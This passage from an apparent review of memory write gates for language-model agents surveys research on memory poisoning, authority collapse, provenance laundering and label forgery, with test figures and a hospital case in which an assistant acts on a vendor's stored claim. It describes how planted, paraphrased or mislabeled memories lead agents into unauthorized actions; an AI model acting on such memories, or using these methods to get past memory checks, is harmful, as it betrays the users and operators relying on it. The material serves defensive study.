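The two memory benchmarks contain no attacks, so they cannot measure how well a write gate defends against memory poisoning. Accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor substitute. If poisoned entries affect one question in a hundred, a perfect defense can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, and a defense that also discards useful entries may lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether a defense detects the influence of poisoned entries.

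### Checks from outside the memory store

In a separate table, Wang and colleagues rated memory systems on five capabilities. The seven systems built mainly to provide memory divide as follows.

| Capability | Full support | Partial | Has the information but doesn't use it | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Handling conflicts between entries | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
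| Detecting stale entries | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Verifying entries against evidence | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Full support for writing means that a system has a documented way to store entries. The table has no column for refusing entries, so these ratings don't show whether a system has a write gate.

Only two rows have full support for verification, and both are for security tools that watch memory from outside. One row combines Fides, which attaches secrecy and integrity labels to information, with NeuroTaint, which uses *taint tracking* (marking untrusted content and following the mark to whatever the content influences). The other row is for Agent-Sentry, which builds a provenance graph to check where tool arguments come from. Only the combined row also has full support for handling conflicts.

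These tools can trace how a run used an entry, but they don't keep the entry's history, and their results are lost when the session ends. In the hospital's case, such a tool might detect in April that the entry shaped the order, but it would have no basis for flagging the entry as suspect unless the entry's source label had survived from March.

All three tools come from preprints. Wang and colleagues say they group each preprint with refereed work that makes the same structural point, but the refereed examples they name are not in the memory table. The finding that verification comes from outside the memory systems is therefore weaker than the finding that the systems themselves lack it.

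### No agreed way to score a record

Wang and colleagues found no agreed measure of how much of a run a tracing system captures or of how often its links are right. A buyer comparing two systems would want to know both.

*Trace completeness* would be the share of a run's events and relations that the trace contains. It is hard to measure because nobody can count the events and relations that went unrecorded. Researchers could do a controlled run in which a reference harness records everything, then score the other system's trace against that record. They would learn little from the score about actions that bypass the harness in real use.

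*Temporal consistency* is easier to measure, since anyone can search a graph for contradictions, such as an agent using a memory entry after new evidence has invalidated it. But an empty trace contains no contradictions, so this measure is useful only alongside one for completeness.

*Provenance accuracy* would measure whether the recorded relations are correct. Even full access to the run isn't enough to settle this, because annotators can defend different graphs of the same events. They may disagree about how finely to divide the steps, or whether an observation triggered a step that the agent had already planned. A score against one official graph would therefore partly measure agreement with its annotators' habits. Wang and colleagues propose three alternatives but don't choose among them.

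Under one proposal, annotators agree on conventions and accept any graph consistent with them. This is fair to the system but a lot of work for the annotators. If ten edges can each be disputed independently, there are 1,024 acceptable graphs.

Another proposal is to score individual edges, giving more weight to those that more annotators drew. Suppose all three annotators drew one edge and only one of them drew another. A system that finds just the first edge would recover 50% of the edges but 75% of the total weight.

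The last proposal is a minimal graph, which keeps only the edges needed to explain the outcome under replay. If either of two memory entries would have been enough, there are two minimal graphs, one for each entry, and the annotators must again choose between them.

Scoring edges seems the most practical, partly because it makes it easy to report instrumented and inferred edges separately, which is another of their recommendations. In the purchase graph, a system that recorded only the seven edges the harness can log would find 70% of the edges but miss the three the hospital most needed.

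### A wider search finds few checks on writing

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., June 2026) surveys 435 works on agents whose behavior depends on stored state, which includes permissions and unfinished tasks as well as memory. The survey started with 97 works and added the rest over fifteen rounds of searching, many of which targeted neglected topics such as deletion, authority and undoing mistakes. A second coder labeled a sample of 236 works without seeing the first coder's labels. Their pooled agreement was 0.82 on which stages a work covers and 0.74 on which properties of stored state it addresses.

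| Stage | Works that touch it |
|---|---|
| Observe (decide what is worth keeping) | 68 |
| Write | 200 |
| Validate (check an entry before it takes effect) | 87 |
| Organize | 128 |
| Retrieve | 269 |
| Act | 141 |
| Update | 127 |
| Forget | 66 |
| Audit | 88 |
| Roll back | 27 |

A work can count toward several stages. Ding and colleagues found that most of the 200 works counted under writing treat it as extracting and compressing facts. Far fewer address which observations deserve storage, largely because most systems apply a fixed extraction policy.

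Of the stages Ding and colleagues describe, "validate" is the closest to a write gate. A new entry stays in quarantine until it passes a check of its authority and source, then enters the live store. Most of the 87 works in the "validate" row filter entries when the agent retrieves them, so the number that study a true gate must be well below 87. Ding and colleagues call validation "the missing gate", though they cite some recent work that narrows the gap, including a 2026 system by Joshi and colleagues that saves the source evidence first and derives facts from it only after validation.

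In their counts, the neglected stages are mostly those where a system has to judge, remove or account for an entry, wherever those stages fall in the cycle. Observing and validating come early but have about as few works as forgetting and auditing, while updating comes late and has 127. This division fits the numbers better than their own summary, which contrasts a heavily studied early part of the cycle with a neglected later part that begins with updating.

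Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on these topics and still found little, which strengthens the evidence that it is scarce. The share of works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, but the targeted search may account for part of the rise.

Even the 27 works on rollback cover three different operations. For the hospital, these would be restoring the memory store to an earlier state, canceling an order still in progress, and reversing a purchase that has already gone through. None of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it uses, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that no benchmark measures repair. Ding and colleagues propose a test protocol that would measure it but have so far run only a pilot.

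### Similar conclusions, different categories

Du's March survey describes no search procedure and gives no count of works, so its statements about what is rare are one specialist's judgment. They agree with the other surveys. Du thinks the question of who decides what to store, retrieve and discard is perhaps the most consequential in memory design and the least discussed.

Du's recommended write path filters out noise, puts dates and names into a standard form, merges duplicates, ranks entries by usefulness and attaches a source and a confidence level. The filter is meant to keep retrieval precise. It would probably admit the vendor's claim of approval, although a later check could use the attached source to assess that claim.

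Du also compares four memory benchmarks and reports that models with almost perfect scores on one of them, LoCoMo, scored 40% to 60% on MemoryArena, where later tasks depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones. Wang and colleagues code whether a capability is present and make no claim about quality, so they give both benchmarks their top rating for memory despite this difference.

Ding and colleagues list provenance among the most often addressed properties, with 153 of 435 works, while Wang and colleagues find it badly underserved. These results are compatible because the surveys measure different things. A paper can count toward the 153 by dealing with where stored information came from, but Wang and colleagues give their top rating only to benchmarks that release labels for three kinds of relation.

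Some of the agreement among these three surveys comes from shared sources, so they are not independent measurements. Both larger surveys cite Du, and all three discuss LoCoMo and MemoryArena.

Curated reviews are least reliable when they conclude that nobody has built something. Wang and colleagues found no tamper-evident or attested traces in the descriptions of the systems they compared, but their comparison table has no column for this property, and many of the systems in it were never meant for audit. Ding and colleagues searched more widely and list a signed, append-only chain of delegations by Dalugoda (2026) and an append-only ledger by Wright (2025). The finding still holds for the system descriptions that Wang and colleagues reviewed.

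Counts of papers can also misrepresent what companies do. Du recommends that production systems log every memory write, read, update and deletion, and reports that some teams find a simple comparison of the store before and after a conversation turn more useful than ordinary logs. Du says research papers rarely discuss these practices, so a survey of papers would miss much of this work.

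## Tests of write gates that select useful memories

Researchers have built several write gates to keep a memory small and relevant. Their tests mostly treat bad entries as noise, so the results are weak evidence of how well the gates would resist memory poisoning. Ding and colleagues found no widely used criterion for what to store that considers an entry's authority and provenance. Most of these gates don't supply one and instead score how new, relevant or reusable a fact is.

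### Reputation, reliability and novelty

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, give each candidate fact three scores:

- *Reputation* rates the contributor by its verification status, past accuracy and affiliation.
- *Reliability* puts the source in a quality tier, using signs such as peer review and corroboration by independent sources.
- *Novelty* is one minus the candidate's highest similarity to anything already in the active store.

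Similarity here is the cosine similarity of two *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions, so their cosine similarity is close to 1.

The gate takes a weighted sum of the scores, with most of the weight on reputation, and stores the candidate if the sum reaches a threshold. Anything below the threshold goes to an archive outside the active store. When a new fact replaces an old one, the old one moves to the archive too, and links between the two record their order.

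The main test used 50 candidate facts for storage. Ten were correct and came from high-reputation sources. The other 40 were distractors from low-reputation sources, designed to resemble the test questions. Claude Sonnet 4 answered the questions from the retrieved facts and also graded the answers. Over three runs with different random seeds, accuracy averaged 13.3% without the gate and 100% with it. The gate admitted 12 to 14 facts, including all ten correct ones. One, one and two right answers out of ten would produce the 13.3% average and its reported spread.

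This small test can still show that the mechanism works when its assumptions hold. Correct facts get lost when wrong ones badly outnumber them, and removing most of the wrong ones recovers the correct facts, even if a few errors remain. But the test can't show how often the assumptions hold, because Zahn and Chana built the data so that the source labels matched the truth. In a separate run, the reliability label alone gave 100% accuracy, while novelty alone gave 58%. When they made 5% of the facts from verified sources false, accuracy fell from 98% to 78%, and at 30% false it fell to 30%.

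The hospital's vendor would probably score well on reputation, since the page was a real company's official website. But the vendor is a good source for its own prices and a poor one for its own approvals, and a single reputation score can't capture that difference.

Zahn and Chana also ran larger tests. With 73 facts from Wikipedia and 292 false statements, accuracy was 98.1% with the gate and 85.2% without it. The gap was smaller because the model had already learned many of the facts in training. With invented drug measurements, which no model could have learned in training, and eight distractors per fact, accuracy was 96.6% with the gate and 32.0% without it.

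The paper argues that the Wikipedia result doesn't depend on labels that reveal the answer, because accuracy was still 96.4% without the reliability label. However, the gate kept its reputation score in that run, and reputation can reveal the answer just as well. A run with novelty alone would have been more informative, but the paper reports one only for the constructed data.

They also claim that filtering at write time beats filtering at read time, where a model checks each retrieved passage before answering. The structural argument is sound, because a read-time filter can choose only among the passages the search returned. If the search returns eight passages and each correct fact has eight distractors, the distractors can fill all eight places. At that ratio in the constructed test, read-time filtering scored 0% and the write gate 100%, though in a single run. On the Wikipedia facts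 at the same ratio, read-time filtering scored 95.9% and the write gate 97.7%. The write gate's more dependable advantage may be that it needed one model call per question, while the read-time filter needed nine.

### Novelty relative to the whole store

Zahn and Chana's novelty score depends only on the closest stored entry. Wang, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *SAGE*, use a score that depends on all of them. (SAGE-Mem, which decides by source, is a different system despite its name.) Let **c** be the candidate's embedding and **m**₁ to **m**<sub>N</sub> the stored embeddings, all scaled to length 1. Then

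*s* = (1/κ) · log[(1/*N*) · Σ exp(κ **m**<sub>i</sub>·**c**)]

novelty = (1 − *s*)/2

Each product **m**<sub>i</sub>·**c** is a cosine similarity. The exponential gives closer entries more weight, and κ controls how much more. SAGE estimates κ from the store, and κ is larger when the entries are tightly clustered.

Suppose κ is 10 and the store has four entries. A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 to all four has a novelty of 0.05. A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 to one entry and 0 to the rest has a novelty of about 0.12. A score based only on the closest entry would be the same for both.

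SAGE then compares the novelty with a threshold τ:

- At τ + 0.025 or above, it adds the candidate as a new entry.
- Below τ, it ignores the candidate as redundant.
- In between, it asks a language model to merge the candidate with an existing entry.

With τ at 0.10, SAGE would ignore the first candidate above and send the second to the model. The threshold falls from at most 0.275 towards 0.025 as the store becomes more crowded. Without this adjustment, almost everything would eventually look redundant.

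The density part of the score may matter less than the example suggests. The estimate of κ grows with the number of dimensions in the embeddings. For 384-dimensional embeddings whose average has length 0.5, κ is about 256, and the two novelty scores become 0.050 and 0.053. In general, *s* differs from the closest entry's similarity by at most log(*N*)/κ. Wang, Brahma and Henao compare adaptive thresholds with fixed ones but don't compare their score with a plain closest-entry score, so it's unclear how much the density part contributes.

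The main comparison is with Mem0, a memory system that asks a language model what to do with each batch of new facts. The test was LoCoMo, which has ten long conversations with about 200 questions each. On all seven small open-weight models, answers overlapped more with the reference answers under SAGE than under Mem0, by 0.03 to 2.4 points out of 100. On GPT-4o-mini, SAGE cut the cost of adding memories from $1.24 to $0.36, while the share of answers that a model judged correct fell from 53.5% to 52.2%. All these models are well behind the best of 2026, so the savings probably carry over to newer models better than the accuracy figures do.

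The savings also vary more than the summary implies. Wang, Brahma and Henao report 29% to 42% fewer model calls during writing on seven of eight models, excluding one on which Mem0 often produced malformed output. But their full table shows a reduction of only 4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of those seven.

A novelty gate can also drop a correction. If the hospital's purchasing office wrote "This vendor is not approved for regulated data", its embedding might be very close to the stored claim's, and SAGE could ignore the sentence as redundant. Wang, Brahma and Henao acknowledge that distinct facts can have similar embeddings.

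### Relevance minus redundancy

Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning What to Retain*, also score relevance to the task. Their gate controls a memory that several agents share while they work on one question, for at most six steps, so it isn't long-term memory. The same rule could serve there, though. The score for a new reasoning step *y* is

ω = λ · sim(*y*, *c*) − (1 − λ) · max<sub>j</sub> sim(*y*, *y*<sub>j</sub>)

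where *c* is the current state of the task, the *y*<sub>j</sub> are the stored steps, and training sets the weight λ. With a weight of 0.6, a relevance of 0.8 and a highest similarity to a stored step of 0.7, ω = 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.20.

The gate turns this score into a probability and decides by a random draw. In the simplified form, the probability is σ(ω) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−ω</sup>), or about 0.55 in the example. The full form in the appendix is σ(β(ω − θ)), where training also sets the scale β and the threshold θ. Rajib and colleagues don't give the trained values of β and θ, so the real probability for this example is unknown. With β at 10, it would be 0.27 if θ were 0.3 and 0.73 if θ were 0.1.

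The scaling must matter because ω lies between −1 and 1, so the simplified form could only give probabilities from 0.27 to 0.73. Even an exact copy of a stored step, with the same relevance of 0.8, would have a 52% chance of being stored. The trained gate stored only 33% to 40% of steps.

When Rajib and colleagues replaced the gate with a rule that stores everything, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 66.7% on GSM-Hard, a set of math problems, and from 89.8% to 84.4% on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. But a setup that passed the whole history to every agent scored 70.3% and 89.1%, close to the gated system's scores. It cost about 1.7 times as much as the gated system on the math problems and twice as much on the programming tasks. The evidence that gating saves money is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves answers.

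### Feedback only on stored facts

A gate could improve over time by checking which facts turn out to be useful, but feedback on its decisions is incomplete and delayed. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. If the gate rejects a fact, no later session can retrieve it, so nobody finds out whether it would have been useful. Statisticians call this one-sided feedback *apple tasting*, because a shopper learns whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Feedback on stored facts arrives late, and a fact that the agent hasn't used yet may still become useful.

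This can make a mistake permanent. If the hospital's gate starts out underrating delivery times and rejects them all, it will never receive the evidence that would correct the error.

The proposed method, Warm-Start UCB, works as follows:

1. It fits a linear score to data from other users, which estimates how likely a new user is to need a fact.
2. It adds a bonus to the estimate, which is larger for kinds of fact with little feedback so far. The sum is an *upper confidence bound* (UCB).
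3. It stores the fact if the sum reaches a threshold based on the costs of storing useless facts and missing useful ones.
4. After a fixed waiting period, it counts the stored fact as useful if the agent has used it and as useless otherwise, and updates the score for this user.

Some useful facts are first used only after the waiting period, so the method lowers the threshold to compensate. If the threshold is 0.30 and 80% of useful facts are used in time, the gate compares the sum of a fact's estimate and bonus with 0.24. A fact with an estimate of 0.20 and a bonus of 0.06 would then be stored, although its estimate alone is too low. The bonus makes it possible to gather evidence about facts the gate would otherwise always reject.

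Ji and colleagues prove that, for a fixed waiting period, the total loss relative to the best threshold rule grows roughly with the square root of the number of facts, so the average loss per fact shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that usefulness is linear in a fact's features and that the user's habits stay the same.

Tests of the method used simulated histories of 20 users. The table shows how often a fact was still in memory when a later request needed it. Every policy evicts the oldest entry when the memory is full.

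| Policy | Short histories, 60 entries | Short histories, 500 entries | Long histories, 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of later use | 69.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Store everything | 17.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% |
| Language model decides (best variant) | 23.9% | 68.1% | 63.5% |
| Score from other users, never updated | 24.4% | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Warm-Start UCB | 24.1% | 84.5% | 76.5% |

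Warm-Start UCB beats storing everything by three to seven points here, but is still far from perfect. Once the memory had a reasonable amount of room, asking a language model which facts to keep was worse than keeping them all, because the model rejected too many useful ones. Products such as Hermes rely on a model's judgment in much the same way. However, the test used GPT-5 mini, and a stronger model might do better.

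Ji and colleagues counted the missed facts by first storing every fact in an unlimited memory and recording which ones later requests needed. A deployed gate has no such memory, so its missed facts can't be counted this way.

Their labels also measure whether an entry helped with a request, not whether it was true. In the hospital's case, the assistant retrieved the vendor's claim in April, and a model checking whether the claim helped with the request would probably have labeled it helpful. The gate would have counted the entry as a success and become more likely to store similar claims.

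### Repeated claims and human judges

In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) present GovMem, a gate that checks whether claims repeated in agents' traces should be stored. Five agents may repeat a claim because each discovered it, or because all five read the same outdated note. GovMem groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event, so they don't count as independent support. It then looks for counterevidence, checks the claim's scope, and promotes the claim to long-term memory, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

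The main measure is *false promotion*, the share of automatically stored claims that people judged unsafe to store without review. On a synthetic benchmark, false promotion was 0.597 with a gate that only counted repetitions and 0.040 with GovMem. The more interesting test used 120 human-labeled candidate memories from 79 real traces and some reports, all from the researchers' own project.

| Policy | False promotion | Sent to review | Good memories stored automatically |
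|---|---|---|---|
| Check source and scope only | 0.371 | 4% | 99% |
| GovMem | 0.032 | 69% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.097 | 38% | 97% |
| Review every claim without independent support | 0.033 | 49% | 88% |

GovMem's false promotion rate of 0.032 is one mistake among 31 stored claims. Qi and colleagues held out 35 candidates while developing the method, and on these the rate was 0.111, which must be the same mistake among nine stored claims. GovMem therefore made no false promotions on the development data. The held-out sample is too small for a precise estimate (the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.375).

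The simple rule in the last row of the table, which sends every claim without independent support to a person, was almost as safe as GovMem, needed less review and stored nearly twice as many good memories. This is a serious problem for GovMem, as Qi and colleagues plainly acknowledge. The labels somewhat favor both methods, because annotators could approve a claim only if its support was independent or explicitly verified.

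The results were worse on traces from two outside coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Two people reviewed 133 candidates and judged none safe to store automatically, rejecting 114 and leaving 19 for further review. Eleven of the 133 had passed an automatic check for verification, but the supposed evidence was usually standard output from a testing tool, a file listing or the agent's own account of its debugging.

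Qi and colleagues chose the 133 claims from a pool of 361 because they were suspicious, borderline or had passed the automatic check, so the result doesn't mean that coding agents produce nothing worth remembering. The two reviewers never approved the same claim. They initially agreed on only 59% of the labels (a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and mostly disagreed about whether to reject a claim or review it further. The finding shows that text resembling a successful test is poor evidence for a memory, and that even people find it hard to distinguish claims to reject from claims that need more review.

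Qi and colleagues also prepared 35 tasks to measure whether wrongly stored memories mislead agents later, but haven't run them. A team would need that result to decide how much review to pay for.

### What remains of a rejected write

Suppose the hospital's assistant read the purchasing office's list of cleared vendors, but a gate rejected the list as redundant. An investigator who looked only at the memory store couldn't tell whether the gate had rejected the list or the assistant had never seen it. The trace might contain the list, but it would show the rejection only if the harness recorded the gate's decision.

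Among these designs, Zahn and Chana's handles rejected facts most clearly, because it keeps them in the archive with their metadata. As they point out, a team can later promote an archived fact or study why the gate refused it. Their experiment confirms only that archived facts remain available, which follows from the design. Qi and colleagues give structured audit records as one reason to choose GovMem over the simpler review rule. SAGE drops redundant candidates, and in Ji and colleagues' model the gate discards a skipped fact and receives no further information about it.

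A useful record of a gate's decision would contain the candidate, its source, the scores, the threshold in force, and the probability and result of any random draw. The rejected text alone isn't enough to reconstruct the decision. SAGE's score and threshold both depend on the store at that moment, so the same fact might pass one day and fail another. Rajib and colleagues' gate makes a random draw, so its decision can differ even when the store is identical.

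An archive could also ease the feedback problem. A team could periodically run old requests against the rejected facts and count how many would have helped, which is close to how Ji and colleagues made their labels. However, the system would have to keep every rejected fact, including personal details. Zahn and Chana's design can delete a fact from both the active store and the archive when someone withdraws consent, but that also removes the evidence of what the gate rejected.

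## Write gates that decide by source: guarantees and tests

The hospital's assistant stored a vendor's claim as plain fact, and a gate that scores novelty or usefulness would not have caught the mistake. Several designs from 2026 instead decide what to store based on its source. Most of them guarantee a specific property, such as that a summary never carries more authority than the texts it summarizes. Almost all of these guarantees hold only if the harness has labeled every source correctly.

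### How often a memory loses its source

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures *authority collapse*, the problem that these gates address. It occurs when a stored memory keeps a claim but loses the limits that the claim's source placed on its use. If a third party reports that a user lives in Seattle and the agent stores "The user lives in Seattle", the agent may change the user's profile in a later session as though the user had asked for it. This can happen without an attacker, and even when the claim is true.

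Zhan and colleagues' benchmark has 350 pairs of conversation histories, built from 50 customer service conversations. In one history of each pair, the user states a fact, preference or rule. In the other, the statement comes from a tool, a third party or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. The surrounding conversation and the later task are identical. Seven models wrote memories from these histories under seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta.

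In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory gained more authority than its source had. The exception, GPT-5.5 with one of the two sets of Mem0 instructions, stored none of the 350 unauthorized claims, so it had nothing to mislabel. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites the 48-of-49 result as one about memory systems, but the test ran the products' writing instructions in a common setup, not the products themselves.

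One bad memory in 350 is enough to count a combination among the 48, so the rates of bad memories are more informative. Those rates ranged from 2.6% to 44.3% across the 48 combinations. Averaged over all 49, the models discarded 74.0% of the unauthorized claims, stored 8.2% with their limits intact and stored 17.8% with too much authority. About two thirds of the claims that reached memory had lost their limits.

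Better instructions make unauthorized claims less likely to gain authority. Under a minimal prompt, 21.6% of them did. The rate rose to 55.8% when the prompt required the model to keep the claim, because the model could no longer avoid the error by dropping the claim. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement lowered the rate to 9.9%, and the model still kept almost as many claims.

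A second test gave each model a ready-made memory and a task that depended on it. The table shows averages over the seven models.

| What the model received | Unauthorized actions | Authorized actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The same, with a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
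| The claim with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The source in the text and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| Every memory labeled by the least trusted source in its history | 5.1% | 5.1% |

The two figures in the first row are nearly equal because the model had no way to tell the cases apart. The last row is the cautious hospital policy from earlier, under which everything from a session is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy page. It would have blocked about nine in ten legitimate actions.

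A correct label worked much better, but the model could still ignore it. GPT-5.4 mini took the unauthorized action in 33.1% of cases when the label was the only indication of the source, so a label that must never fail needs a program to enforce it.

In the full pipeline, a model picked the message that best supported each memory, and a program converted the sender's role into a label. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while completed authorized actions went from 139 to 140. On the 70 pairs that Zhan and colleagues had held out, unauthorized actions fell from ten to none, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

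In provenance-graph terms, these labels depend on inferred links. Shah and Kathrotia warn that an attacker can target a model that assigns labels, because the model has to read the untrusted text.

### A summary may not outrank its sources

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, turn the requirement into a rule called *non-amplification*. They rank sources from least to most authority: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user confirmed, system. For a claim *q* in a memory *m*,

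auth(*q*, *m*) ≤ min {auth(*o*<sub>i</sub>) : *o*<sub>i</sub> ∈ supp(*q*)}

where supp(*q*) is the set of observations that support the claim. A claim that combines a user's remark with a web page has the authority of the web page. The only exception is an approval that the platform itself has recorded for the same user, target, type of risk and scope.

The rule applies to each claim separately, so one untrusted page does not taint a whole summary. This avoids the losses in the last row of the table above if the system can identify which observations support each claim.

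Their middleware, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, stores the label with the entry and enforces it when the agent acts. The model writes the text of a memory, but only the platform can set the label, so writing "user-confirmed" in the text has no effect. Before a tool call, a program finds the memories connected with the call's arguments, takes the lowest authority among them, and compares it with the minimum required for the action.

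| Action | Minimum authority |
|---|---|
| Reading | External |
| Navigation | User history |
| Purchases, credential changes and other outside effects | User confirmed |

"Trusted tool" refers to the tool's identity. If an authenticated browser returns an attacker's page, the content remains external.

In a synthetic test, 28 of 30 attacks succeeded without a defense and none with the firewall, which also allowed all 12 legitimate actions. In another test, Xu and colleagues stored 3,680 web pages as memories and found no unauthorized action, whereas a filter that looked for suspicious prompts let 61% of the attacks through. Every attack lacked the confirmation that the gate requires, so these zeros follow almost directly from the rule and show that the code applies it.

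The tests of separate parts are more informative. With careful wording in the memories but no gate, attacks succeeded in 97% of synthetic cases with one model. Without reliable source labels, the gate stopped every attack but also every legitimate action. One comparison on AgentDojo, an existing security benchmark, is harder to interpret. Success on legitimate actions rose from 4% without a defense to 100% with the firewall. A gate that only blocks actions could not cause this increase, so the two setups must differ in some other way. One known difference is the prompt for writing memories.

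The guarantee depends on the platform's labels. When Xu and colleagues removed the source information from 20% of cases, no attack succeeded, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81%. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, nearly one for each forgery.

### What was machine-checked

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) fixes each memory entry's authority according to its source when the entry is written. Untrusted text may not justify any consequential action, an agent's own notes may inform such an action but not justify it, and input from users or trusted tools may justify it. Anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted.

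This is meant to stop three ways of *laundering* a source:

- The agent rewrites hostile text as a note of its own.
- A trusted tool repeats the attacker's content.
- The attacker plants the same claim several times so that it looks corroborated.

An untrusted value can still lead to an action if two independent trusted sources confirm it or if the user authorizes the action. Each authorization covers a specific tool, value and amount, and works only once. Removing the option of confirmation by independent sources reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 96% to 77%.

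The title promises "machine-checked guarantees", which covers several things of different strength.

- A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, examined a small abstract version with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. In none of its 3,270 reachable states did an untrusted entry justify an action without the required approval.
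- In the same small model, the checker found a successful attack on any gate that decides by content or by alterable derivation links: store untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it. It also found a violation when Louck switched off the origin labels.
- A further run began from every state of the model that satisfies the safety condition, including unreachable ones, and confirmed that no single step breaks the condition.
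- A separate exhaustive test ran the actual code on 120 configurations and 64 sets of confirming sources.

The claim that the result holds for any number of entries and sessions rests on an argument by hand, as Louck acknowledges.

The small model also leaves out the hardest step, which is working out which sources a new piece of text came from. In the small model, paraphrasing changes an entry's text and derivation link but cannot change its origin. In a real agent, a summary is new text, so its origin has to be determined. Louck's monitor does this at tool calls, where the output inherits the lowest trust among the inputs. It cannot follow a value that the language model assembles in its context from several fragments, which Louck lists as a limitation.

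In tests on eight models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defense. With the origin-bound gate, none of the 192 attempts in each of the three laundering channels succeeded, so the true rate in each is probably below 2%. Louck built both the attacks and the versions of the rival defenses that those attacks defeated.

*PerMIT* (2026) offers stronger proofs of a similar kind. Its integrity theorems correspond to proofs in Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. The proofs treat the model as an arbitrary strategy, so they hold whatever the model does. The harness controls access to memory and tools, and labels each stored block as typed by the user, confirmed by the user, composed by the agent or untrusted. A block composed by the agent cannot endorse anything by itself. The theorems assume the harness is uncompromised and do not cover what an attacker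 could learn from timing.

### Rejection without a trace in the store

The designs above store an untrusted entry and limit its use. A gate can also refuse the entry, but that may be too late if the agent has already written it. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory*, a paper listed at ICML, addresses this with its Mediated Write-Path design. The running agent has no credential for writing to the store. It can only propose updates, which a single gate commits or rejects.

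The guarantee, called *core non-formation*, is that after the gate rejects a candidate, the store contains no row or embedding for it and the store's version number has not advanced. This held in all 150 attack trials of a controlled test with trusted source labels.

The most useful comparison is with a system that had the same policy but wrote first and rolled back afterwards. The rollback removed the row and the embedding, but the version number had already changed. The rejected text was also visible to probes before the rollback, so another session could have read it.

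Text that the gate rejects may still be in the model's context during the running session, so the design also ties the gate's verdict to the agent's loop. Rejected text reached the next reasoning turn in every trial without this link and in none with it.

The harness can keep the audit trail that investigators need by storing rejected candidates in a separate log that the agent cannot read. This is compatible with non-formation, which as defined covers only the memory store.

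The label tests used the attacks whose rejection depends on a correct label. With random errors in 20% of the labels, the rate of non-formation stayed at or above 86.7%, but it collapsed when an attacker forged the labels on which rejection depended. Resistance to random errors is a poor measure of security here, because an attacker needs only one entry to be mislabeled and will choose which one.

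### From evidence to belief, and back again

Some claims are worth storing before anyone knows whether to rely on them. *Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026) presents SAGE-Mem, which keeps *evidence* separate from *belief*. The agent may store an observation as evidence, but the system promotes it to belief only if it has enough support, the support is independent, and nothing conflicts with it. The vendor's claim would stay evidence until another source supported it.

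The test added attacks to LoCoMo's long conversations. According to Pandey's project page, a defense that acts only at retrieval admitted every hostile write, while SAGE-Mem admitted 0.4%. SAGE-Mem's caution also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed under attack from 0.655 to 0.418. (The abstract of *Before It Persists* gives 0.642 and 0.460 for a conservative setting.) A comparison method, RSum, admitted the same share of hostile writes and completed nearly as many tasks (0.410), so separating evidence from belief showed no clear advantage over RSum on this test.

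Results on web browsing depended on the type of attack. A version made for browsing blocked all 388 attempts to overwrite an answer. An extended version was tested against a broader set of five attacks, which also used text in images and image captions. It cut hostile writes from 25.5% to 3.7%, but hostile content still affected 36.9% of retrievals. One admitted entry can turn up in many searches, which may explain why the retrieval figure is so much higher.

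Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, borrow a distinction from databases, where writing a value and committing it are separate steps. An agent first stages a tentative record, which other agents normally can't see. Four checks follow:

1. The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority of 0.9 or more.
2. The record must be valid at the current time.
3. It must not lose a conflict with an existing record. If the rival arrived after the transaction began, the new record fails as stale. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user.
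4. Nothing it derives from may be awaiting revocation.

MemTX is unusual in how it handles mistakes. When someone revokes a belief, the system follows recorded derivation links to find everything based on it, but misses anything whose link was not recorded. It revokes derived beliefs, quarantines summaries and profiles so that the agent can rebuild them, and marks tool actions either for compensation or as having irreversible effects outside the system.

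Li and colleagues checked these rules by exploring about 5.5 million states of the working code, with at most four records and three simultaneous transactions. They found a defect, a missed repair after an aborted transaction, which is a good reason to check code as well as abstract models.

Li and colleagues state two limits on the guarantee about irreversible actions. In the highest risk tier, the store must contain at least one record that has passed all the checks, but the action need not rely on that record. The experiments with language models used only the lower tiers, where the gate requires just that no tentative record is still pending.

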